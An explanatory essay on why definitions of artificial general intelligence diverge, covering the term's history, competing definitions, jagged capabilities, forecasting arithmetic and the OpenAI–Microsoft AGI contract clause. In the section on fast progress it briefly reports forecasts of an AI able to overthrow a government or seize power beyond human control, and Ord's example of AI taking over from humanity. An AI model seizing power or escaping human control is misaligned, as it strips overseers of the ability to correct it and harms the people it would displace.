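# Defining artificial general intelligence: why the definition matters more as the technology gets close, and whether the disagreement can be settled

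## What AGI has meant, and the ways a definition can fail

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with broad ability, rather than one that does a single thing well. Most people who use the term are comparing the machine with humans, but they disagree about how broad its ability must be, how high a level it must reach, and whether to judge it by its skills, its capacity to learn, or its effect on the world. The leading AI companies name AGI as their goal, so a lot of money and planning depends on a term with no agreed meaning.

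People have long complained that the term AGI is ill-defined. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the risks of advanced AI, addressed the complaint in 2013 in *What is AGI?* It sensibly replied that people had done useful work on numbers and self-driving cars without a precise definition of either. MIRI then thought AGI was several decades away, and expected to choose a new working definition as AGI got closer. By 2026 there were many definitions, and existing machines met some but not others.

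### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper that Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, wrote in 1997 for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. He feared that self-replicating factories and "advanced artificial general intelligence" would set off an arms race. He used the phrase to mean systems that equal or outdo the brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can replace a human mind in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". They did not have to be conscious or work as brains do. The paper combines almost all the elements that later definitions separated: comparison with the brain, learning, the ability to do human work, and upheaval, which was the paper's main subject.

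The term spread by another route. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad, human-level abilities. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel told the story in 2011 in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, adding that he learned of Gubrud's paper only some years afterwards. He had rejected "strong AI" because it implied that every existing system was "weak", which seemed unfair for a chess program as good as Deep Blue, and because the philosopher John Searle had already used it for a thesis about whether computers can have minds. Goertzel also acknowledged that the new name was flawed, since no real system will ever be totally general and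 nobody has a totally clear idea of what "intelligence" means.

The term AGI reflected a disagreement among AI researchers. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, recalls in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that some researchers thought their colleagues had settled for "narrow AI", systems that master one task such as chess, and had lost sight of the original ambition. Joanna Bryson, who was also working in AI at the time, remembers the term as a pejorative that separated people doing meaningful work from everyone else. A rough contrast was enough for either purpose, because a chess system like Deep Blue was clearly not general and nobody had to decide where generality begins.

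### Four families of definition

Once people tried to describe the goal itself, they went in at least four directions.

One family of definitions takes the human mind as the standard. In Hassabis and Manyika's *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), a published conversation, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defines AGI as "a system that exhibits all the cognitive capabilities the human mind has". He reasons that the brain is the only proof that general intelligence is possible, so we cannot be sure we have built it until a system matches everything the brain can do. This is a very high bar, because he counts the best that any human brain has done. He suggests training a system only on what people knew in 1910 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The definition measures range and consistency, not price or usefulness, so a machine could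 take over most office work and still fall short because it could not produce a new theory in physics.

OpenAI looked to the labour market instead. Its charter, from 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". What counts here is output that somebody would pay for, and the machine has to do better than people, where matching them was enough for Hassabis. How the system gets its results is irrelevant, and so is its ability to learn a trade that did not exist when its makers trained it. Unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children, has no obvious place. (A later agreement with Microsoft reportedly used a cruder economic measure still, 100 billion dollars of profit.)

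François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, thought that any list of accomplishments was the wrong thing to measure. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that developers can give a system skill at a known task by building in knowledge of it or by supplying unlimited training data, so that skill is little evidence of how the system would cope with something new. He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into new skills. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs his tests, accordingly defines AGI as "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans". This definition leaves out what a system can already do and what that is worth. A system that could do every existing job might score badly if it had needed vast amounts of data to learn them, and a quick learner might score well before it knew anything.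 Chollet also treats general intelligence as a matter of degree, always relative to some range of tasks.

The fourth family defines AI by its effects on the world rather than by comparison with minds. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) explained what the grant-maker Open Philanthropy would pay attention to. He preferred the term "transformative AI", meaning AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Such a system need not be general. His examples include software that greatly speeds up a few important sciences, and perhaps a leap in surveillance. The definition captures what a funder or a government may care about most, but whether a system meets it depends partly on what societies do with that system, and it might take years to find out.

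### The choices inside a short phrase

People can disagree even within a single family of definitions. Google DeepMind has described AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Fletcher and Khan (2026) point out in *Pathways to AGI* that "humans" could mean the best person at each task, a person picked at random, an average, or even many people working together. The choice matters because no individual is the best at everything, so a machine that matched the best person at each task would already exceed anyone who has ever lived. MIRI noticed a similar difficulty with a test based on vocational exams, doubting that any single human could pass them for a long list of jobs.

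Definitions can also leave unclear which tasks count. In *agi (disambiguation)*, on jasmi.news, Jasmine Sun asks whether "cognitive" covers doing your taxes, writing a poem, negotiating a salary or falling in love. Early pictures of AGI included physical tasks. According to Mitchell, common definitions dropped them when it became obvious that robots would keep struggling to handle objects, and AGI came to mean what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. But in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Hassabis adds the bodily control of elite athletes to his list of requirements.

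A definition that requires a machine to do "most" work needs a unit for measuring work, such as jobs or wages. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, of whom 60 earn 20,000 dollars a year and 40 earn 80,000. A machine that can do all the work of the lower-paid group covers 60 per cent of the jobs but only 27 per cent of the wages, while one that can do all the work of the better-paid group covers 40 per cent of the jobs and 73 per cent of the wages. Each machine does "most" of the work by one measure but not the other. Tasks also differ in length, since one may take a person a second and another a month. According to AISafety.info's glossary of rival terms, the AI researcher Richard Ngo has proposed including the time in the label, so that a "1-second AGI" can do most of what takes a human one second, and a "1-month AGI" can do things like reviewing scientific papers or developing new apps.

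Reliability is easy to overlook because a test score is an average. If a system gets each step of a job right 95 per cent of the time and cannot catch its own mistakes, it will finish a job of twenty independent steps without error about 36 per cent of the time. Whether that is human-level depends on the job and on how often people get it wrong. Cost matters too. A machine that does an accountant's work for ten times an accountant's salary has matched the accountant in ability but not in cost. Tools also affect the comparison. An accountant presumably has a spreadsheet, and a model usually runs inside a harness, the software that gives it memory, tools and repeated attempts. The same model may pass a test with a good harness and fail without one.

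Karnofsky made several of these choices openly. Besides his rough definition, he gave a more detailed one that a system could meet in any of three ways. One was to perform, unaided, the tasks that made up the majority of full-time jobs in the world in 2016, or more than half of total wages, at a cost in the same range as employing people. Fixing the year keeps the target from moving as jobs disappear. Even so, he called the result "far from precise" and noted that neither definition strictly implied the other. In 2023, a team at Google DeepMind proposed graded levels of AGI that left even more undecided. Scientific American observed that the scheme did not specify which tasks to use, how many of them make a system general, or how to establish the human level for comparison.

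### Vagueness, ambiguity and verbal disputes

It helps to keep apart three kinds of trouble that people tend to lump together as "nobody can define it".

A term is vague when it has borderline cases that no further fact would decide. You can count every hair on a man's head and still not know whether to call him bald. "Highly autonomous", in OpenAI's definition, is vague in this way. If a system works alone for two days but needs a person to approve each purchase, we can learn more about what it does by testing it, but that won't settle whether to call it highly autonomous. Somebody can draw a line, but any exact line will be partly arbitrary.

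A term is ambiguous when different speakers attach different meanings to it. "First floor" means street level to an American and one flight up to an Englishman, though each is sure which floor they mean. AGI is ambiguous as well as vague. AISafety.info notes that some people have applied the term to Gato, a single model that could do many different tasks, but more often people reserve it for systems with at least human-level general competence.

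A written definition does not always prevent misunderstanding. Luke Muehlhauser, a colleague of Karnofsky's, reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. They had heard about a "fourth industrial revolution" and took "transformative" to mean a change of that size, when he and Karnofsky meant something far larger. To show the scale they had in mind, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history, on which the original industrial revolution had a far greater effect than the Black Death or either world war. The confusion was understandable, since the word was already in use for smaller changes. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes business consultants and others writing about AI's transformative effects on organisations, a much smaller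 change than Karnofsky meant.

A verbal dispute is a disagreement that arises only because the parties use a word differently. Two people arguing over whether Europe's highest mountain is Mont Blanc or Elbrus may agree on the height and location of both, and differ only over where Europe ends. Some of the argument about AGI looks like this. Late in 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that AGI was under-defined, and that he wished everyone could agree we had already gone past it. When Kantrowitz put this to Hassabis in January 2026, Hassabis answered "absolutely not", and said that AGI should not become a marketing term. Kantrowitz suggested that a machine able to do everything on Hassabis's list would be a superintelligence, meaning an intellect far beyond humans in virtually every domain. Hassabis disagreed, because individual humans had done those things.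 That exchange is about which label to use. But Hassabis also thought that the systems of the time were nowhere near inventing a theory like Einstein's, and anyone who disagreed with him about that would still disagree if they both stopped using the word "AGI".

A definition can avoid all these faults and still be a bad one. In 1958 the AI pioneer Allen Newell and his colleagues wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual activity. This was a clear test, and would now be called an operational definition, a procedure anyone can use to decide whether a term applies. Machines passed the test in the 1990s, and hardly anyone concluded that they were generally intelligent.

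### Jagged capabilities

Chess was a reasonable choice as a test of general intelligence. Nobody is born knowing the game, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and Chollet observes that we can safely infer a general ability to learn other things too. That inference fails for a machine whose designers did the learning for it. Newell and his colleagues partly anticipated this when they allowed that there might be some trick that was very effective but as different from human thought as the wheel is from the leg.

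People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a statistical pattern psychologists call the g factor. What it signifies is disputed, but while it holds, different respectable tests of ability will pick out roughly the same people. Machfine abilities are less regular. Researchers call them jagged, meaning that a system can be far above humans at some tasks and below them at others. Some of this unevenness has been known since 1988 as Moravec's paradox, the observation that what people find easy is often hard for machines, and vice versa. But it also appears within a single subject. Hassabis said in the conversation with Manyika that the models of the time could solve very hard Olympiad problems but slip on elementary mathematics when the question was posed slightly differently, which a human mathematician would not do.

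Because AI abilities are jagged, a system can fit one of the four families of definition without fitting the others. When AGI was still imaginary, people naturally pictured a kind of artificial person who would learn as we do and therefore think as we do, could hold down a job, and in large numbers would change the world. For an AGI like that, the choice of definition hardly mattered. Karnofsky himself expected that anything fitting the usual descriptions of AGI would probably count as transformative too.

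A machine might write software and draft contracts better than nearly anyone, having learned from more text than a person could read in a thousand lifetimes, yet be unable to find its way around an unfamiliar kitchen. Hassabis would not call it AGI. Under OpenAI's definition, whether it qualifies might depend on whether one counts jobs or wages. Chollet would judge it by how quickly it learns something new rather than by its software and contracts. Whether it is transformative depends on its effects on science and industry, which perhaps nobody could assess for a decade.

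## Why a vague target matters more as it gets closer

When MIRI decided in 2013 to leave a better definition until AGI was closer, the delay did almost no harm. People who used the term were looking decades ahead, so whether the machine would have to find its way around an unfamiliar kitchen made no difference to anyone's plans. The question matters more once machines can do some of what people meant by AGI but not the rest. Several writers have explained this change with the analogy of a journey. Their analogies are similar, but they illustrate different parts of the problem.

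### Two clouds and a drive

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" because the term covers many related points rather than a single one. Seen from the narrow systems of the early 2000s, such as spam filters, every point in the cloud lay in roughly the same direction, so people could follow what a speaker meant by "AGI" without a precise definition. Her favourite definition, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, begins "you know, the big AI thing", which is too vague to test whether a system qualifies but works as a rough indication of the general idea. By 2026, she argues, the best systems were inside the cloud, past some people's definitions and well short of others', so the term no longer indicated a single direction.

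Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, gives the example of a drive from Los Angeles to the Bay Area. For the first couple of hundred miles, "the Bay Area" is all the driver needs to know, because the same road leads to San Francisco, Oakland and San Jose. When the road divides, the name is no vaguer than before, but the driver now has to choose a lane, and the choice depends on which city they are going to. The passengers may also discover that one was picturing San Jose and another San Francisco, a difference they could easily have missed all morning.

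In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord tells a story about hikers in a valley who see a mountain whose top rises through the clouds. They talk about what it would be like to stand inside a cloud, or above one. Hours later they notice a faint haze. It thickens until they can see ten metres ahead, then nine, then eight, and afterwards it thins out again. Nobody can say at which step they entered the cloud, though they were plainly inside it at some point and plainly above it later.

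For Ord, AGI is the cloud and superintelligence is the clear air above. He thinks both concepts are useful despite their blurred edges. The hikers expected poor visibility in the cloud and could rope themselves together without agreeing where it began. But he concedes that such concepts help most while the hikers are on the ground planning their route, and much less once they are in the haze. In 2026 he thought it was "already getting a bit misty". A piece in *Nature* that February had argued that the best systems of the time should count as AGI. Ord would set the bar somewhat higher, but he agreed that the matter was debatable.

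Toner's and Ord's clouds need different remedies. Toner's consists of separate points, which different people have in mind when they use the same word. Her complaint is mainly about ambiguity, which two people could deal with by telling each other which point they meant. Ord's cloud is a single thing with no edge, so the problem is vagueness, which can trouble even one person thinking alone. He notes that a person's own definition may be so loose that, even looking back, they would have trouble naming the year in which a machine met it. Irving's picture includes a fork in the road, where somebody must make a decision that depends on the missing detail.

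Another commenter under *AGI is Here* compared the problem to asking "Which way is my house?", which is a sensible question from across the city but a silly one in the hall. From five kilometres away, a house 20 metres wide takes up about a quarter of one degree of the view, so you can treat it as a point. From 20 metres away, its width equals the distance and it fills more than 50 degrees, which is too much to treat as a point.

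### The arithmetic of getting closer

The same thing happens with dates. Suppose a single scale measures everything that matters, and the best AI system gains 10 points on it every year. A lenient definition of AGI requires 100 points, a middling one 110 and a strict one 130. The table shows how long the best system would take to meet each definition from different starting scores.

| Best system's score | Lenient (100) | Middling (110) | Strict (130) | Gap between lenient and strict, as a share of the longest wait |
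| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −200 | 30 years | 31 years | 33 years | 9% |
| 0 | 10 years | 11 years | 13 years | 23% |
| 50 | 5 years | 6 years | 8 years | 38% |
| 90 | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years | 75% |
| 105 | met 6 months ago | 6 months | 2.5 years | |

At −200, three experts who predict AGI in 30, 31 and 33 years seem to agree. At 90, their definitions and view of progress haven't changed, but they now predict it in one, two and four years and seem to belong to different camps. At 105, one says that AGI arrived six months ago and the other two say that it doesn't exist yet, so the dispute is about whether AGI exists rather than when it will arrive.

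A system at score *x* that gains *r* points a year will meet a definition set at *L* points in (*L* − *x*)/*r* years. It therefore meets the strict definition (130 − 100)/*r* years after the lenient one. This gap does not depend on *x*, so it stays at three years whatever the system's current score. As a share of the wait for the strict definition, the gap is (130 − 100)/(130 − *x*), which rises to 100 per cent when the system meets the lenient definition.

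When the target is far off, the choice of definition also matters less than the pace of progress, which nobody knows. If the pace could be anything from 8 to 12 points a year, then from −200 the lenient definition is between 25 and 37.5 years away, a range of twelve and a half years. A forecaster at that distance should study the rate of progress rather than the definitions. From 90, the same uncertainty about pace moves the date by only five months, while the choice of definition moves it by about three years, so a forecaster should first decide exactly what they are forecasting.

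By Toner's count, serious people announced in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 that AGI had arrived, while others still thought it was a decade or more away. Some of that is real disagreement about machines, but at 105 points a good deal of it would exist even among people who disagreed only about the definition of AGI.

### When abilities come apart

Assuming a single scale would suit the smooth progress that Toner says once seemed possible, such as from mouse to chimpanzee to human or from preschooler to PhD. It doesn't suit jagged capabilities, where a system is strong at some tasks and weak at others.

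Suppose a machine has two abilities, reasoning and learning on the job, and both start at −200. Ann, Ben and Carla all set the bar for AGI at 100, but Ann requires either ability to reach it, Ben requires the average to reach it, and Carla requires both abilities to. If each ability gains 10 points a year, all three definitions are met after 30 years, and the three may never learn that they meant different things. If reasoning instead gains 12 points a year and learning gains 8, the average still gains 10, but Ann's definition is met after 25 years, Ben's after 30 and Carla's after 37.5. Ann and Carla agree about the bar and the average pace of progress, yet their dates are 12.5 years apart. When Ann's definition is met, the machine's learning score is 0, two-thirds of the way from its starting point to the bar.

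This kind of gap is also hard to foresee. The difference between the two abilities grows by four points each year, so someone looking at only the first two years would find them eight points apart and conclude that progress was smooth.

The figures of 12 and 8 are only illustrative, but people who work on AI do describe abilities that could arrive years apart. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told George Musser that generality and level of intelligence are independent. Pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate, so he dates AGI to the arrival of machines with language. Joscha Bach, who was also among the early users of the term, wants a machine that learns from far less reading than today's systems need.

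Ord sees another possible gap, between being clever and being good at a job. He told Robert Wiblin (2026) on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a superintelligence trained inside a data centre might resemble a brilliant new graduate. It could be the best applicant for an entry-level job in journalism and still never have dealt with the uproar over a controversial story. You also wouldn't put it in charge of Apple, where the work depends on relationships, trust and a feel for the company's culture. He guesses that it would need between six months and 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job. Many copies could shorten that time by pooling their experience, but they couldn't experience events that haven't happened yet. If he is right, a definition based on intelligence could be met up to two decades before one based on work.

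In an interview with Thought Economics, the philosopher Nick Bostrom was discussing whether machines have moral status when he said that the range of possible minds is enormous and that AI is not a single thing we either have or lack. His remark also applies to definitions of AGI, because machines can develop in many different ways and need not reach milestones in the order people expected.

### Decisions that come due

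The longer a decision takes to carry out, the sooner the definition of AGI starts to matter. In his Forethought essay, Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have an effect, including the time to plan, sell, write and publish it and for people to read it. Suppose an author in the table's scenario wants that effect before AGI. She will be in time on every definition if she starts when the best system scores below 50, and too late even on the strict one if she starts above 80. The definition decides whether the book is worth writing only if she starts between those scores. For a project that takes one year, the range is 90 to 120, and for a promise that falls due the moment AGI arrives, it is 100 to 130.

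The definition of AGI matters at different times for different decisions, so it is slightly too simple to say that it matters more as AGI approaches. It matters early for slow decisions and last for automatic ones, in which one party has to pay another, or give something up, as soon as a system counts as AGI.

Those are also the arguments that people most want to win. In the early 2000s hardly anyone stood to gain from one definition over another. By September 2026, according to Musser, the term had guided trillions of dollars in investment. People who choose a definition at 105 points can see which candidate definitions the latest machine already meets and whom each would favour, which they could not have seen at −200. This is a hidden drawback of MIRI's otherwise sensible plan to wait.

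Toner worries more about people's ability to think together. She imagines three people who believe they mean the same thing by AGI. One means o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, with access to tools. Another means AI that could run civilisation without humans, and the third means a machine that works exactly like a human brain, including consciousness. If they sat on a committee, they could vote unanimously to have safeguards ready before AGI without agreeing on the deadline. For the first person it passed in the spring of 2025, for the second it arrives when AI can run civilisation without humans, and for the third it may never arrive.

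People also use the word as a warning. *AGI is Here* argued that the latest models could reason, plan, pursue goals and attempt most human tasks, and called them "minimum viable AGI", just general enough to deserve the label. Its author explained in the comments that he hoped the announcement would prompt people to act to reduce the risks. One reader thought it might backfire, because people who try a machine that somebody has called AGI and come away underwhelmed may ignore the next warning. The reader preferred to describe what AI could do three years ago, last year and last month, which is alarming whatever you count as AGI.

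Ord lets the decision pick the threshold. He forecasts the point at which AI changes civilisation, because plans that come to fruition afterwards are likely to suffer serious disruption. His examples are AI that could take over from humanity, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the world's rate of technological progress. For somebody planning a career, that is a better target than "AGI". But his examples might arrive in different decades, so he has exchanged a large cloud for a smaller one. (Toner would rather drop the word and name particular milestones.)

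### Was there ever anything there?

A critic could accept the arithmetic and still conclude that people quarrel more about AGI now perhaps because they have finally looked at the idea closely and found nothing in it. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender would have some sympathy with this view. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), they call the term "a vague signifier" and argue that its definitions mostly suit the economic arrangements of the people trying to build it, or the mystique of fringe ideologies. Melanie Mitchell told the radio programme Science Friday that she is not fond of the term because it is so ill-defined and because it assumes that humans have something like general intelligence.

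Irving's example of the drive gives an answer. The Bay Area has no exact boundary, and people can argue about whether Santa Cruz belongs to it. But it is still a real place, and knowing its name is enough for a driver to head towards it rather than towards Arizona. He needs a more specific destination only when he is close and has to choose an exit.

This works only if the destinations lie in roughly the same direction from the start. If the passengers had meant San Francisco, Las Vegas and San Diego, they should never have shared a car. "AGI" seems to meet this standard moderately well. Researchers who wanted something more general than a spam filter did get machines that were visibly more general. Even Toner, who wants to retire the word, grants that ChatGPT was general in a way that AI systems before large language models were not. But chess, which Newell and his colleagues took for a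 landmark in 1958, turned out to be on a different road. The idea gave people a rough direction, but those who relied on it for details got some of them badly wrong.

Mitchell's doubt about human intelligence, if sound, would be just as sound with AGI two centuries away, so the growing disagreement is no evidence for it. The disagreement does give some support to Hanna and Bender's suspicion about money, because if they are right, we would expect more competing definitions as more money came to depend on them. But a thing can exist even if people have selfish reasons for defining it as they do.

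The computer scientist Julian Togelius (2025) raises a more awkward objection to the economic definition. Which tasks are economically important depends on the technology of the day. Highly trained monks once copied manuscripts by hand, and typesetting was a viable job until desktop publishing. If we took the definition literally, he argues, we would have reached AGI several times already. As the important tasks change, so does the bar in the table. If it rose by 4 points a year while machines gained 10, the wait to meet the lenient definition would grow from 30 years to 50, and if it rose by 10, machines would never meet it.

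Karnofsky froze his list of jobs at 2016 for this reason, but a list frozen in 1800 would be mostly farm work, much of which machines now do. Togelius's examples show that the economic definition needs a date and that the choice of date is partly arbitrary. A person at 105 points could not ignore that, as a person thirty years from the target could.

### The quarrel as a sign of arrival

Some people reason that if arguments about the definition grow as AGI gets closer, the loud arguments of 2026 may show that it is close. The commenter on *AGI is Here* who wrote about the house leaned this way, saying that we can't usefully treat AGI as a point precisely because we are near it. Critics have parodied this inference by arguing that the Second Coming must be near because people disagree so much about what it will look like.

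There is a real mistake behind the joke. AGI being near may cause quarrels over its definition, but other things cause them too, so the strength of a quarrel as evidence that AGI is near depends on how likely it would be if AGI were far off. Suppose you think there is a 50 per cent chance that AGI is near, and a 90 per cent chance of a loud quarrel if it is. If a quarrel would be only 10 per cent likely with AGI far off, hearing one should raise your estimate that AGI is near to 90 per cent. But if hype and investment would make a quarrel 60 per cent likely even with AGI far off, your estimate should rise only to 60 per cent.

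Excitement has been a poor guide to how close AGI is. In *Ways to think about AGI*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans counts a wave of excitement every few decades since 1946, each followed by disappointment. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being within three to eight years. He was predicting a machine that nobody had built, whereas in 2026 people were arguing over whether particular machines that anyone could try already qualified.

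Once there is a candidate machine, testing it gives better evidence than the argument about it. After you know which definitions it meets, how much people argue adds no information. But you still can't tell how near AGI is until you choose a definition. At 105 points, people argue because a machine has met the lenient definition. The strict one may be two and a half years away, or 25 years if progress slows to a point a year. The commenter claimed to have felt "inside the house" since GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, so the feeling had lasted seven years.

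### If machines pass through too quickly

The discussion so far has assumed slow progress. If machines gained 100 points a year on their way through the human range, the three years between meeting the lenient definition and meeting the strict one would shrink to less than four months, and arguing over which one marked AGI would hardly seem worthwhile. Some well-informed people expect roughly this kind of progress. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gave a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nothing slows development.

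Others expect it to take much longer. Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) features Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expected superintelligence in 2027, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median date for full automation was 2040. They differed mainly on how likely it was that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce machines more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 per cent and Erdil at around 20. Dismissing the definitions because the gaps will be short therefore relies on a disputed forecast.

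Fast progress in one ability may also leave others behind, as with Ord's brilliant graduate. Christiano replies that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still have abilities that left humans with very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. Both could be right, since a machine might be unfit to run Apple but still capable of seizing power. In that case, a definition based on jobs would stop mattering before any machine met it.

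However, the gap as a share of the longest wait doesn't depend on the rate of progress. When the best system scores 90, the strict definition is four times as far away as the lenient one, whether the waits are four years and one year or 21 weeks and five. People who can act within weeks therefore have as much reason to care about the difference as before. But diplomats who need two years to negotiate a treaty would have to settle on a threshold much earlier. At 100 points a year, they would have to start when the best system scored −100 to be in time for the lenient definition. The three definitions would then be 2, 2.1 and 2.3 years away, and hardly anyone would see a reason to choose between them.

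## The OpenAI and Microsoft contract, and laws that avoid the word

In 2019 Microsoft and OpenAI signed a contract that depended on the arrival of AGI, when neither had much reason to choose between definitions of it. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* recounts that Microsoft supplied 1 billion dollars and computing power in exchange for access to OpenAI's technology, and that OpenAI insisted on an exception for AGI. The Information reported in 2025 that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the exception because people in the industry thought of AGI as a fantasy. Over the next seven years the companies tried using a board's judgement, a sum of money and a panel of experts to tell when AGI had arrived. In April 2026 they settled on dates instead. They did not publish the contract, so outsiders know about it from the companies' announcements,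 journalists who saw documents or spoke to insiders, and testimony in a lawsuit.

### A decision for OpenAI's board

The software developer Simon Willison (2026) collected the clause's changing wording in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. In July 2019 OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, which implied that it would not license AGI itself. OpenAI's charter already defined AGI by economically valuable work, but the announcement described a system that could master a field of study to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one human. A machine that ran call centres, payrolls and accounts departments without supervision might satisfy the charter without being a world expert in anything. The announcement's description might also fit a machine that fails the charter's definition, such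 as a world expert in law, medicine and mathematics that needs a person to check on it every hour.

In November 2023, VentureBeat reported that, according to OpenAI's website, the six directors of the non-profit that controlled the company would decide when a system was AGI. That system would then be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". The IP (intellectual property) licenses gave Microsoft the right to use OpenAI's models, code and methods. Under this wording, Microsoft would have kept the older technology but lost the more valuable new system. Some accounts suggest a wider loss. The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, published in 2025, describes a right to cut off Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology.

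This arrangement left the decision to the board without specifying a test for it to apply. That has some merit, since a board can examine the actual machine instead of applying a definition written years earlier, and it is clear whether the board has voted. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat that it was unusual to leave such a question to a board, though he saw no legal obstacle. He thought it could lead to a "big dispute" if OpenAI was sincere about its non-profit mission, because that mission could conflict with Microsoft's commercial interests.

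OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI, and Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. But a declaration would have hurt OpenAI, which still needed Microsoft's money and computers, so the power to make one was probably more useful as a threat. The threat's usefulness depended on whether anyone would believe it. Suppose that losing access would cost Microsoft $100 billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the board could declare AGI and make the declaration hold, Microsoft's expected loss is $100 million. At one chance in ten, it is $10 billion. The clause's value can therefore rise a hundredfold without any change to its wording, if AI systems improve enough that a declaration no longer looks absurd.

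Microsoft had reason to care who OpenAI's directors were. If six people could end its licence by voting that a system was AGI, replacing some of them could change the decision about the same system. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, who returned within days. According to GeekWire, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in 2026 that during those days he had objected to two candidates for the board because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom he had suggested, later joined it. Nadella said that Altman and other insiders had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them. GeekWire's account does not connect any of this to AGI.

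### A hundred billion dollars of profit

When Microsoft invested a further 10 billion dollars in 2023, the companies added a financial condition called "sufficient AGI", according to The Decoder's summary of reporting by The Information. Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that the company's AI could generate the maximum profits its investors were entitled to. Willison quotes an earlier report by The Information that put those profits at about 100 billion dollars for the earliest investors, including Microsoft. Microsoft's own share was 92 billion at the time.

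The 100 billion dollar figure came from the terms of the investment and had nothing to do with intelligence. At the time, OpenAI capped what its investors could earn, and at that figure the earliest of them would have received everything they had been promised. That is a sensible threshold for dividing up a company's income, but it could change for reasons unrelated to AI. Nadella was questioned in court about a January 2023 memo that projected a return to Microsoft of 92 billion dollars on 13 billion invested. A footnote provided for an increase of 20 per cent a year from 2025, which would bring the 92 billion to about 191 billion after four increases. If the test followed the cap, an AI that qualified as AGI in 2024 could have fallen far short in 2028, even if it was no less capable.

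Profit is easy to measure and served here as a proxy for AGI, but one can exist without the other. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made a net profit of about 100 billion dollars in 2024, mostly from advertising, and nobody calls the software that ranks its advertisements AGI. A machine that could do any job might earn very little if three rival companies had machines just as good and cut their prices. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* pointed out that OpenAI did not expect an annual profit until 2029. If the definition had required profits already earned, OpenAI probably could not have met it until the 2030s, whatever its systems could do.

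However, the later report said that OpenAI did not have to earn the profits, only to have AI capable of generating them. This brings back much of the vagueness that the number seemed to remove, because potential profits have to be forecast, and the forecast depends on prices, competitors and how many years are counted. A total of $100 billion could mean $5 billion a year for twenty years or $20 billion a year for five. Microsoft had the right to approve the method of calculation, so the companies could have ended up arguing about the forecast's assumptions instead of the meaning of AGI. That would have put Microsoft in an awkward position, since to keep its rights it would have had to argue that OpenAI's products could not earn very much, while telling its own shareholders that OpenAI was a good investment.

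By the middle of 2025 the companies were quarrelling openly. OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure its business. Microsoft wanted the clause removed and OpenAI refused, according to The Decoder and a Reuters story in Arab News, *Microsoft and OpenAI dueling over artificial general intelligence, The Information reports* (2025). Each chief executive held a view of AGI that suited his company. Altman suggested that AGI was close. Nadella complained of "AGI hype" and said the real test would be growth of 10 per cent a year in the world economy. At that rate the economy would double about every seven years, compared with about every 23 years at 3 per cent. His test resembles Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI because it measures effects on the world. It would also have protected Microsoft's licence for as long as the economy was slow to respond.

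The negotiators also discussed replacing AGI in the contract with artificial superintelligence. This would have made the trigger remote again, as it was in 2019, and the definition less pressing for a while. But nobody had a more exact definition of superintelligence than of AGI, so the same dispute would have come up later.

### An independent panel

On 28 October 2025 the companies announced a compromise. OpenAI would still decide when to declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration (Microsoft, 2025). The agreement also made less depend on whether AGI had arrived. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any that came after AGI. The arrival of AGI would end Microsoft's exclusivity, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to confidential research methods, though that access would end in 2030 in any case.

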